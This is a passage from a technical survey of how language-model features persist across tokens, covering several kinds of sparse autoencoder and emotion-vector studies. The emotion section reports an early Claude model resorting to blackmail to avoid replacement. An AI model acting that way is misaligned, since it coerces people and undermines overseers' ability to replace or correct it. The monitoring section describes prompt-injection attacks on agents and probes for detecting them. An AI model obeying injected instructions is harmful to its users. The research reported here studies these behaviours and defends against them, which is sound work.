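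$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_t + \sum_j w_{\tau,j}\, f_{j,t-\tau}\, d_j$$

Here $f_{j,t-\tau}$ is the earlier activation and $\hat{x}_t$ is the ordinary reconstruction. The weights were fitted on 200 documents and tested on another 100.

At lag one, the mean weight was between 0.068 and 0.091, depending on the model and the type of SAE. An activation of 10 at one token therefore added about 0.7–0.9 along the same direction at the next token. Like the persistence score, this effect depended on the real context, and the mean weight was within 0.001 of zero when the past activations came from shuffled documents.

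Past activations improved the reconstruction only a little. In Pythia, they removed 0.6–0.9% of the SAE's remaining error at lag one and 0.1–0.2% at lag 32. In Gemma, they removed about 0.4% at lag one and 0.02% at lag 16. The error rose slightly with activations from shuffled documents.

These percentages reflect only what the SAE missed, so they don't measure how much of a feature persists. If a feature is still active at the next token and the SAE captures it fully, its past activation adds nothing. A positive weight appears when the SAE misses part of a feature that is still active. For example, these SAEs keep about 20 active features per token, so a feature that drops from strength 10 to strength 3 may be left out. The mostly positive weights therefore suggest that standard SAEs miss many features that remain weakly active at later tokens.

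Persistence varied widely between features, and a minority had weights of zero or below. Luo and colleagues took this as a reason to build SAEs that learn a separate decay rate for each feature.

### A small set of slow directions

An SAE's features are not necessarily the directions that change most slowly across tokens. In a preliminary 2026 experiment, a researcher searched directly for the slowest directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents from the C4 corpus, each 1,024 tokens long.

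The search is closely related to slow feature analysis. It looks for directions $v$ that maximize

$$\frac{v^{\top} C_{\text{lag}}\, v}{v^{\top} C_0\, v}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of the residual stream with itself at the same token, and $C_{\text{lag}}$ combines its covariances with the streams several lags away. The numerator rewards directions whose values predict their own later values. The denominator stops the search from simply choosing directions with a large variance.

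The experimenter compared 256 directions found by the search with 512 random directions and the top 256 principal components, the directions along which the stream varies most. The experimenter measured timescales on documents that the search had not used. The 90th percentile was 17 tokens for the directions from the search and at most one token for both the random directions and the principal components.

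A few directions accounted for most of the long timescales. The experimenter subtracted the median timescale of the random directions from each direction's timescale and added up the excess. About 31 directions made up roughly 80% of the total excess among the directions tested. This percentage does not measure their share of all the information the model retains.

Next, the experimenter mixed these directions at random, to check whether the whole space they span is slow or only the chosen axes.

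| Directions in the mixture | Median timescale in tokens |
|---|---|
| The slowest one alone | 492 |
| The slowest 2 | 298 |
| The slowest 5 | 116 |
| The slowest 13 | 30 |
| All 31 | 25 |
| Only those ranked 17 to 31 | 14 |
| The top 31 principal components | 1.5 |

Almost any mixture of the 31 directions changes slowly, but the longest timescales depend on the first few. The 492 figure is less certain than the others because the documents were only about twice that long.

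Deleting the top principal components from the residual stream removed almost all the persistence of slow directions fitted on separate documents, even though the principal components themselves are fast. Deleting an equal number of the slowest directions had the same effect, while deleting 256 random directions had very little effect.

Both results can hold if the slow signal is spread thinly over many components. For example, a slow signal could make up 1% of the variance of each of 100 uncorrelated components of equal size, while the other 99% changes completely from token to token. Each component would have a lagged correlation of only about 0.01, but the right combination of all 100 would recover the slow signal and have a lagged correlation close to 1. Deleting the 100 components would remove the signal, although none of them is slow by itself.

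As a control, the experimenter shuffled the tokens within each document. The 90th percentile fell from 17 tokens to 1, so the slowness depends on token order, not just on which words a document contains.

But shuffling also breaks up stretches of similar text. On a web page with a long price list followed by a product description, a feature that responds to digits would be high throughout the list and low afterwards, giving it a long timescale. Shuffling would scatter the digits over the page and shorten the feature's timescale, even if the model computed it from the current token alone. The experimenter plans further controls that shuffle whole sentences or paraphrase the text, which would disturb these stretches less.

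The slow directions mostly seem to track the style and source of a document. The experimenter looked for runs of at least eight tokens in the top 5% of a direction's values. A typical mixture of the slow directions had such runs in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for a mixture of the top principal components. The text in these runs differed mainly in register, subject area, formatting, page templates and leftovers from web scraping. These descriptions are rough because they are based on simple text patterns and only ten sampled directions from each group.

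The experiment subtracted each document's mean, which removes the contribution of any style that stays constant throughout the document. The slow directions more likely respond to changes within a page, such as the switch from an article to a privacy notice.

All of these results come from one layer of one model on one corpus. Web pages contain a lot of boilerplate, and a corpus of proofs or novels might produce different slow directions. The web documents gave evidence of values that hold steady over a passage, but not of variables that the model updates as it works, such as a running count.

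### Carried forward or computed again

In all three studies, values at later tokens resemble those at earlier tokens in the same layer. The earlier values can't have caused the later ones, because attention passes information only to higher layers. Either an attention head in a lower layer copied the information from an earlier token, which counts as carrying it across tokens, or the lower layers recomputed the feature from similar text nearby.

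Recomputation alone could keep a feature elevated across many tokens. Even a model with access to only the last five tokens could keep a French feature elevated through a thousand tokens of French text.

A direct test would keep the recent text the same and change only what came before it. For example, a 100-token passage that could appear in either a court judgment or a personal letter could be placed after an opening from each. Suppose a feature for legal writing, which has an average strength of 2, has strength 6 at the end of the passage after the judgment and 3 after the letter. The passage is identical, so attention must have carried the difference of 3 from the opening. If the strength were 6 in both cases, the model would have computed the feature from the passage itself.

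None of the three studies makes this comparison. Luo and colleagues' shuffled documents change both the recent and the distant text, so they can't separate the two explanations. Shuffling tokens has the same problem.

The slow-direction experiment gives one hint that the model carries information forward from earlier tokens. The slow directions overlapped more with the outputs of attention layers than random directions did, even after correcting for the tendency of attention outputs to lie along the top principal components. But this overlap doesn't show that attention keeps the slow directions elevated. The model could also plausibly recompute them at each token, since a few words are often enough to recognize the content they represent, such as a privacy notice or a page template.

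The plural feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov traced through the clause after "birds" is a clearer case of carrying. Nothing in that clause shows that the subject is plural, so the information must come from "birds" through attention. But the feature lasts only about ten tokens, and there is no similar evidence for features that stay elevated for hundreds.

### Why persistence across tokens is compatible with cancellation across layers

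If an SAE feature is active at one token, its direction tends to remain elevated at later tokens. But in many models, what a layer writes tends to point partly against what the previous layer wrote.

Persistence is measured by comparing the strength of a direction in the accumulated residual stream at two positions, while cancellation is measured by comparing the separate contributions of two layers at one position. A layer can therefore subtract part of a feature at every token and still leave the feature elevated at all of them.

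Suppose layer 11 removes 20% of the feature from the earlier worked example:

| | Average over all tokens | When the feature is active | Sixteen tokens later | $R_j(16)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before layer 11 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Layer 11's contribution | −0.4 | −2 | −1.2 | |
| Strength after layer 11 | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

Layer 11 opposes the feature in every column, but all three strengths shrink by the same proportion, so the persistence score does not change. The lagged correlation does not change either, because scaling $p_t$ by 0.8 at every token multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of $\rho(\tau)$ by 0.64.

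Llama-3.1-8B shows both patterns. It is one of the clearest examples of cancellation between neighbouring layers, and one of the two models in which Lubana and colleagues found that context explains most of the variance in a residual stream. However, their result concerns whole streams, so it doesn't establish that later layers partly cancel the features that persist across tokens.

Cancellation would affect persistence if a layer removed different proportions of a feature at different tokens. Suppose layer 11 left the feature unchanged at the token where it was active but lowered it from 6 to 2 at the token sixteen positions later. If the overall average stayed at 2, the persistence score would fall from 0.5 to zero. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results suggest that most damping is more even across tokens than in this example, since MLPs damped a write from another token only slightly more than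 the current token's own. But they tested whole writes, so a layer could still make particular features persist for fewer tokens.

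## Dictionaries that give features a memory

Standard SAE features tend to stay elevated across tokens, although SAE training does not reward finding such features. Since 2025, researchers have built several kinds of SAE that use earlier or neighbouring tokens. The features of these SAEs usually look steadier, but some of that steadiness may come from the SAE rather than the language model.

### Why ordinary SAEs treat tokens as independent

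Lubana and colleagues prove that the training objective of an ordinary SAE contains a hidden assumption about text. The objective is a sum with one term per token:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \lVert x_t - W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z_t \rVert_2^2 + \mu R(z_t) \right)$$

Here $z_t$ lists the feature activations at token $t$, $R$ is the sparsity penalty and $\mu$ is its weight. The proof treats this sum as a negative log probability. In Bayesian terms, the reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood, which is how well the activations account for the data. The penalty corresponds to the prior, which is how plausible the activations were beforehand. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum of penalties into a product:

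$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\mu \sum_{t} R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t} \exp\big(-\mu R(z_t)\big)$$

The joint probability is a product of one factor per token, and all the factors have the same form, so the prior treats tokens as independent and identically distributed. Under this prior, a French feature is no more likely to be active at token 51 if it was active at the previous fifty.

A top-k SAE also limits the number of active features for each token separately, so the same argument applies. A common variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, with $k$ per token on average. This links the tokens in a batch, because one token can use more features only if others use fewer. But training usually shuffles tokens from many texts into each batch, so this link doesn't depend on the tokens' order in a text.

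The prior also implies that the number of active features should be about the same at token 5 and token 500, although the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream grows over a text. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit on active features is too small, an accurate SAE has to use different features for states that are close together. For example, suppose the states near some point vary in three independent ways, and the SAE may use only two features at a time. Any fixed pair of decoder directions covers only two dimensions, so the SAE has to switch between pairs. A gradual change in the residual stream can then look like features switching on and off. How often this happens depends on how states vary within a small neighbourhood, which cannot be inferred from the intrinsic dimension measured across many texts.

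Data can also override a prior. Neighbouring residual streams are similar, so an SAE that processes them one at a time will often activate the same features. To see what the SAE loses, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the streams of a text into gradual and rapid changes across positions. For each part, they compared the pattern of similarities between tokens with the pattern in the SAE's activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.54 for the rapid part and 0.35 to 0.37 for the gradual part. So standard SAEs capture some gradually changing content, but capture rapidly changing content better.

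### Temporal SAEs

Before training, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, designate 20% of the dictionary's features as high-level and the rest as low-level. They assume that high-level information, such as the topic, stays roughly constant within a text, and that high-level features alone can reconstruct most of each state, while the low-level ones add the details.

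The training objective therefore penalizes the reconstruction error twice, once using only the high-level features and once using all of them. It also has a contrastive term. For a batch of $N$ tokens, let $z_i$ be the high-level activations of token $i$ and $z_i'$ those of the token just before it in the same text. The main part of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i, z_i')\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\cos(z_i, z_j')\big)}$$

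and a second part swaps the roles of the tokens and their predecessors. The term is low when each token's high-level activations resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of the other predecessors in the batch. Without that comparison, the SAE could make neighbours similar by giving every token in every text the same activations.

Once trained, a Temporal SAE still processes one token at a time and has no memory of its own. A high-level feature can therefore stay steady across tokens only if it detects something steady in the residual stream.

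Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, the Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance in the stream, compared with 75–76% for standard SAEs. To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues divided each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by the change in the stream at that point, so lower values mean smoother features. In Gemma, the average was 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones.

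Linear probes on these SAEs identified the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from better than probes on standard SAEs did. They identified parts of speech about as well. The result for subjects is more informative than the result for questions, because the contrastive term already trains the high-level features to tell texts apart.

The choice of comparison token also affects which features the method finds. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token in Pythia with a random one from up to about 25 tokens back, the probe's score rose by 0.11 for question identity but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech and 0.02 for subjects. The timescale of the features found therefore depends partly on the designer's choice, although the features have to exist in the stream.

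In a qualitative test, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin, and plotted the eight most active features of a Temporal SAE. Most features switched at the boundaries between texts, but some stayed active in later, unrelated text. Because a Temporal SAE has no memory, that activity must reflect something in the later residual streams. The model's attention may have carried information there from the earlier text, or the features may respond to something the later text happens to contain.

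Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same two models and found no clear difference in persistence scores between the high-level and low-level features. In Pythia, their high-level features were also less smooth than the low-level ones (0.18 versus 0.11), the reverse of the original result (0.09 versus 0.17). A feature's assigned group is therefore not a reliable guide to its timescale.

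### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method for which Lubana and colleagues trained their prediction module, splits each state into a part that the context predicts and a novel part:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

The two parts share one dictionary $D$. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. It encodes the current state and all earlier ones as long lists of activations.
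2. A learned attention layer takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, using the current state to choose the weights. This gives the predicted activations $z_{p,t}$.
3. It scales the prediction to fit the current state and subtracts it.
4. An ordinary top-k or BatchTopK SAE encodes what remains as $z_{n,t}$.

Only the novel part has to be sparse, so the assumption of independence now applies to new information instead of the whole state.

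On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73–79% of the variance, depending on the type of text, about as much as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part made up 74–81% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64–66% for the novel part.

A vector shared by all states could produce this gap. Suppose every state is the sum of a fixed vector of length 8 and a varying vector of length 6 at right angles to it. A predictor that always returns the fixed vector accounts for 80% of each state's length and 64% of its squared length, but none of the variance. So a predicted part that makes up 80% of the length is no evidence that 80% of the information comes from context.

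There is better evidence that the predicted part follows slow content. Its match with the gradual changes in the stream was 0.75, about twice that of a standard SAE. Lubana and colleagues also generated 50 stories with marked events and subtracted the average activations to remove anything common to the whole story. Predicted activations were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. For standard SAEs and the novel part, similarity was low in both cases.

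Some of this similarity would appear whatever the model did. If two neighbouring tokens each receive a plain average of the previous 20 tokens, their averages share 19 of 20 terms and have a correlation of 0.95, even if the tokens are random numbers. Sharp boundaries between events are harder to explain this way, because a plain average would take 20 tokens to clear the previous event. Comparing with a plain average would show how much the learned attention contributes.

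Lubana and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They gave Gemma a sequence of words that followed a random path through an invented network of nine words, so the model could learn the connections only from the sequence. They edited the final state to make it resemble the state for another word in the network. When they used the predicted activations, the edit changed the next-word prediction as expected for four of the nine words. No other set of activations allowed such edits.

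Luo and colleagues were less successful with the method. With the same number of features and training tokens for each type of SAE, it explained 62% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. Its attention layer also added about 1.07 billion parameters. Differences in training may partly explain why their results were worse. Lubana and colleagues used twice as many tokens. They also report that the novel part sometimes dominates and makes the prediction useless. They often saw this in Llama and fixed it by using BatchTopK, whereas Luo and colleagues used top-k for the novel part.

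### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues' alternative, the Persistent SAE, needs only one extra number per feature. An encoder computes sparse activations $a_{j,t}$ from the current token, as usual. Each feature $j$ then updates a stored state:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

The decoder reconstructs the residual stream from the states $h$ instead of the activations $a$. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. No one labels features as slow or fast in advance.

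If a feature receives no new activation, its state shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at each token. It has halved when $\lambda^n = 0.5$, so the half-life in tokens is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}$$

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median in Pythia-160M) | 0.3 | Almost nothing |
| 0.44 (95th percentile in Pythia-160M) | 0.8 | Almost nothing |
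| 0.9 | 7 | Almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3% |
| 0.999 (the maximum) | 693 | 70% |

Most learned half-lives are thus shorter than one token. The highest coefficient among the example features Luo and colleagues list is 0.918, for a cosmology feature in Gemma, which gives a half-life of about 8 tokens. Larger models tend to have higher coefficients, but even in Pythia-12B the 95th percentile is 0.622, a half-life of about 1.5 tokens.

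These values are low even though standard SAE features often remain elevated for hundreds of tokens. $\lambda$ reflects only how much the SAE gains from storing a feature's old value, and that gain is small if the encoder can detect the feature again at the next token.

The update rule also makes a feature with a long memory slow to respond. Suppose a property appears and stays, so that the activation jumps from 0 to 10. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the state is only 1 at the first token and 6.5 at the tenth. The feature would therefore reconstruct the start of every passage badly, which pushes $\lambda$ down regardless of passage length. A high $\lambda$ suits features whose activations are scattered over a passage and need averaging.

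Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest coefficients slow (164 of 16,384 in these SAEs). They chose this cutoff themselves, since the coefficients vary continuously. The slow features tend to concern broad subjects, such as cosmology or ethnic discrimination. Fast features, the half with the lowest coefficients, more often mark specific strings, such as "function" in JavaScript code. Features with higher coefficients also activate relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, which fits the evidence that some models collect context there.

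The added memory reduces accuracy only slightly. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. Their states contain about 500 nonzero entries per token instead of 20, but most are small remnants of earlier activations. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance in Gemma, versus 72% for BatchTopK.

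### Tracking the subject of a text

To find out what the slow features represent, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on five subjects and trained linear probes to predict the subject at each token. The table shows the results for Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The middle two rows show results for BatchTopK SAE activations averaged over time with the same update rule.

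| Representation | Variance explained | Probe on 1% of features | Probe on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned $\lambda$ per feature | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1% are random features in the first two rows and the slowest features in the last two. The slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE's features carry nearly as much information about the subject as the whole dictionary. In the last row, the encoder learned its features and their timescales together. Learning the timescales after the features did not concentrate information about the subject in a few features.

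But when the probe could use every feature, simple averaging detected the subject best, ahead of the Persistent SAE. The subject stays the same throughout a passage, so averaging removes noise and makes the subject easier to detect. The fixed average reconstructs the stream poorly, however, explaining only a quarter of the variance, or a third with a retrained decoder. These results support the Persistent SAE as a compact way to find slow content, but they do not show that a learned memory captures more of that content than a fixed one.

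### Monitoring for prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later, so a signal that lasts is useful for monitoring.

Luo and colleagues tested this on records from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for such attacks. The agent was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a separate model, Gemma-2-2B, read the records as a monitor. They used only attacks that had failed, because a successful one usually ends in an obviously harmful act, such as a bank transfer, which a monitor could flag without detecting the injection.

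A linear probe was trained at the last token of the untrusted text to distinguish injections from harmless content, then applied up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs detected injections best at the original token, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

A state stored at the time of the injection can hardly explain that. Even with a coefficient of 0.918, less than a trillionth of it would remain after 350 tokens. Unless some features in the probe had coefficients close to the maximum, the slow features must have become active again after the injection. Luo and colleagues also suggest that renewed activity contributes, and that it may reflect earlier context still present in Gemma's residual stream. Alternatively, the later text may contain clues. For example, an agent that refuses an injected instruction might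 say so, and that statement would be part of the monitor's input.

For the causal test, the researchers cut each record at a chosen distance from the injection and asked Gemma whether to flag it, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. From each representation they took the 128 features with the largest probe weights and added up their decoder directions, weighted by those weights, to get a steering vector $v$. They scaled $v$ to 10% of the residual stream's length and added or subtracted it at the last token of the question. If $s$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the effect is

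$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\langle s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v) \big\rangle$$

The vector from the slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance. The vectors from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

So the slow features' directions can influence the monitor's answer. But the experiment adds a fixed vector at a single token and doesn't use the SAE's stored states. It also doesn't show that Gemma normally uses these directions to decide. One way to test that would be to remove the slow features' contribution from the stream and check whether the monitor then misses real injections. The intervention acted on the monitor, so it doesn't show how the Llama agent resisted the attacks.

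### Turn-averaged SAEs

Researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme took a simpler approach to conversations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Their solution is to average the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an SAE on the average:

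$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert_2^2$$

Averaging weakens anything that appears at only a few tokens. In a turn of 200 tokens, a feature with strength 20 at one token adds 0.1 to the average, while a feature with strength 2 at every token adds 2. But a feature with strength 20 at 20 scattered tokens also adds 2. The method therefore doesn't require any feature to persist, and reordering the residual streams within a turn wouldn't change the result. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses this method partly because features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly.

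They trained it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with about a million real conversations. In one example, the assistant incorrectly claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, while an ordinary SAE's top features were about digits and arithmetic.

In larger tests, a Claude model judged written descriptions of each turn's features. Given ten candidate turns, it matched the descriptions to the right one 74% of the time for turn-averaged features and 95% of the time for the strongest features of an ordinary SAE. When it had to choose the list that described the turn more completely, it picked the turn-averaged one 80% of the time. Averaging thus loses details that identify a text but keeps more of its general character.

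However, the preference depends on the judge. In a check with several set-ups, supplying the beginning of the judge's answer reduced the average win rate for turn-averaged features from 83% to 49%, no better than chance. With a smaller judge, turn-averaged features won more often than not, whether or not the beginning was supplied.

Turn-averaged features also make attribution graphs smaller. For a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers would have about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. Der and colleagues tested such graphs with a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction. For each of eight questions, the relevant paragraph's share of influence was 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points higher than for a neutral question. Graphs built from an ordinary SAE gave almost the same figures, so this result does not depend on the averaged dictionary.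 It also doesn't require persistence, because the model can retrieve an instruction from the system prompt through attention when it writes its answer.

### Found in the model or added by the method

| Method | What the designer fixes | Where steady features can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Which features are high-level, and which earlier token to compare | The residual stream only |
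| Temporal Feature Analysis | That an average of earlier tokens predicts part of the current one | The residual stream or the averaging |
| Persistent SAE | Exponential decay at one rate per feature | The residual stream or the stored state |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Where each turn begins and ends | Guaranteed, because each feature has one value per turn |

A Persistent SAE itself makes states smoother across tokens. Even if the activations at different tokens were unrelated, states $k$ tokens apart would have a correlation of $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.918$, that is 0.92 for neighbouring tokens and 0.43 for tokens ten apart. Smooth states are therefore evidence of persistence in the model only if their correlation exceeds this baseline.

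Comparing the states with the activations that feed them is a more direct check. In Gemma, the slow features scored 0.03 on the smoothness measure when Luo and colleagues used the states, but 0.26 when they used the activations. The second score is worse than a BatchTopK SAE's 0.14. In a text that joined passages on four subjects, the slow states of two tokens were on average 0.57 more similar if the tokens came from the same subject. For the activations of the same features, the difference was only 0.03. Most of the visible steadiness therefore comes from the averaging, although averaging can reveal the subject only if the activations contain some information about it.

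The ranking of the timescales seems to reflect real differences between features. Luo and colleagues started training with coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the median coefficient always ended between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. Features with higher coefficients also had higher persistence scores. The averaging cannot have produced those scores, because they come from the language model's own streams.

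Training a Persistent SAE on texts made of unrelated sentences would test the ranking further. The high coefficients should fall if they depend on continuous documents. If they stay the same, they more likely reflect patterns within sentences or the way the SAE is trained.

Researchers could also separate the SAE's memory from the language model's by setting all the SAE's states to zero just after an injection, then running it on the later tokens. Any signal that survived would have to come from later residual streams. Continuing every record with the same harmless text, like the shared passage after the court judgment and the letter, would also rule out clues in the later words.

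## Information held in place and information looked up when needed

Suppose a story mentions at token 5 that Anna is furious, then describes her garden for the next 300 tokens. When the phone rings at token 306, predicting how she answers depends on her mood. The model could have kept an anger feature elevated at every token of the garden description. Alternatively, the feature could have stayed low during the description, and an attention head could retrieve her mood when needed from the cached keys and values of token 5.

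Both options depend on attention, because nothing in the garden description reveals Anna's mood. To hold the feature for 300 tokens, attention heads have to fetch it from earlier text at every token, whereas with lookup they fetch it only where the model uses it.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions are a useful test case because in people they usually outlast the event that caused them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion's name or synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and setting.

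The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, and then over all the stories for an emotion. If $\bar{x}_e$ is that average for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = (I - P)\Big(\bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}\Big)$$

Here $P$ projects onto the directions that account for half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, so $I - P$ removes variation mostly unrelated to emotion. The projection $v_e \cdot x$ measures how active the emotion is at a token. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

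These vectors influence what the model does. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the stream's usual length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

Even in the stories used to build them, the emotion vectors were most active where the text revealed or expressed the emotion. They were built by averaging over whole stories, which could instead have picked out a direction that stays constant throughout a story.

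### The same words after a different beginning

In one pair of prompts, a user says that married life has lately been really "hard" in one and really "good" in the other, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. As with the passage placed after a court judgment or a personal letter, any difference in the model's activations on the shared words must come from attention to the earlier text.

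In the early layers, the two versions differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all in the party sentence. In the late layers, the "happy" vector still differed in the party sentence. The gap peaked at "throwing", near the start of the shared words, then stayed small for the rest of the sentence. It grew large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

So the model carried emotional context forward, but not at a steady level. A new lookup to prepare the reply would explain why the feature rose again at the colon, since a feature that only faded with distance would have kept falling. A second pair of prompts differed only in the dose of Tylenol, which was 1,000 milligrams in one and 8,000 in the other. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active after the larger dose, and the difference again peaked just before the reply. Both prompts are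 only a few dozen tokens long, so they are weak evidence about longer texts.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared emotion activity at the colon with emotion activity in the reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as one in which a user says that AI makes them nervous. The model generated 20 tokens of each reply. Emotion activity at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for the punctuation mark at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that activity at the colon accounts for 76% of the variance in the reply average, and activity at the punctuation mark accounts for 35%.

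The model's activations at the colon before a reply seem to reflect the emotion of that reply. This correlation has been interpreted as the model preparing an emotion at the colon and carrying it into the reply, but it doesn't show that the model retrieves the emotion from the colon at later tokens. Once a reply contains the words "I'm concerned", the model can compute the emotion from those words.

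The clearest sign of lookup comes from 16 texts about two people with different emotions. Each text names both emotions and later refers back to both people. For example, when "her" referred to a calm friend, the vector for calm was low at "her" in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. "Her" has no emotional content of its own, so the model must have retrieved the right person's emotion from the earlier text.

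### The search for a constant emotional state

These results concern the emotion that matters for the next few words. The model might also represent a character's lasting emotional state along some other direction. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a preamble describes how a character feels, and the character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or talks about something else. They trained a logistic regression probe to identify the emotion from the residual streams during that character's turns. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

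| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

All five figures are far above chance. A probe for emotion should do best when the character expresses the emotion, but this one did better in three of the other four conditions. The probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues that happen to differ between emotions.

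The probe also generalized poorly to ordinary documents. Its activations there were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little recognizable emotional content. The lack of recognizable emotion is weaker evidence than the low activations, because a character's unexpressed emotion would not be visible in the passage.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not treat the probe as evidence of a constant emotional state. If such a state exists, they think the model either represents it nonlinearly or leaves it implicit in the keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed. They also think an assistant that seems to stay in one mood may be activating similar emotion concepts again at each step.

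### What a failed probe cannot prove

The failed search is evidence against a single linear direction that tracks a character's emotion in every kind of text, but it doesn't rule out a representation whose direction depends on who is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues found something like this when they trained separate probes for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The two sets of directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Both sets worked whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two invented characters, so the model does not seem to have a separate direction for the assistant's own emotions.

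Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied this kind of representation in more detail. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, one after another, in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the end of every sentence and trained a probe that could read the same trait along several different directions:

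$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} x_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(R_e^{\top} x_t\big)$$

Each $W_k$ is an ordinary linear probe, called a slot. The weights $\alpha$ determine how much each slot contributes to the predicted trait of character $e$ at token $t$.

One slot learned to read the trait of the character under discussion, and another learned to read the previous character's trait. If Alice comes first and Bob second, the tokens about Bob contain both Alice's trait and Bob's. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so a probe trained on the current character's trait would mostly fail to detect the previous character's. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the text.

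Bogdan and Lindsey report that when the model answers a direct question such as "Is anyone tall?", its attention heads look up the trait at the tokens that originally described the tall character. The model doesn't use the copy of Alice's trait held at Bob's tokens for such questions. That copy helps with questions about neighbours, such as who came after Alice or whether two characters have conflicting traits.

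A method can also miss information that the model is using. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with fixed line widths, which requires tracking how many characters are in the current line. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but the Jacobian lens (their readout of words the model is disposed to say) showed no numbers. When they asked the model for the count in the same passages, the lens did show numbers. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the stated count, but not the line breaks.

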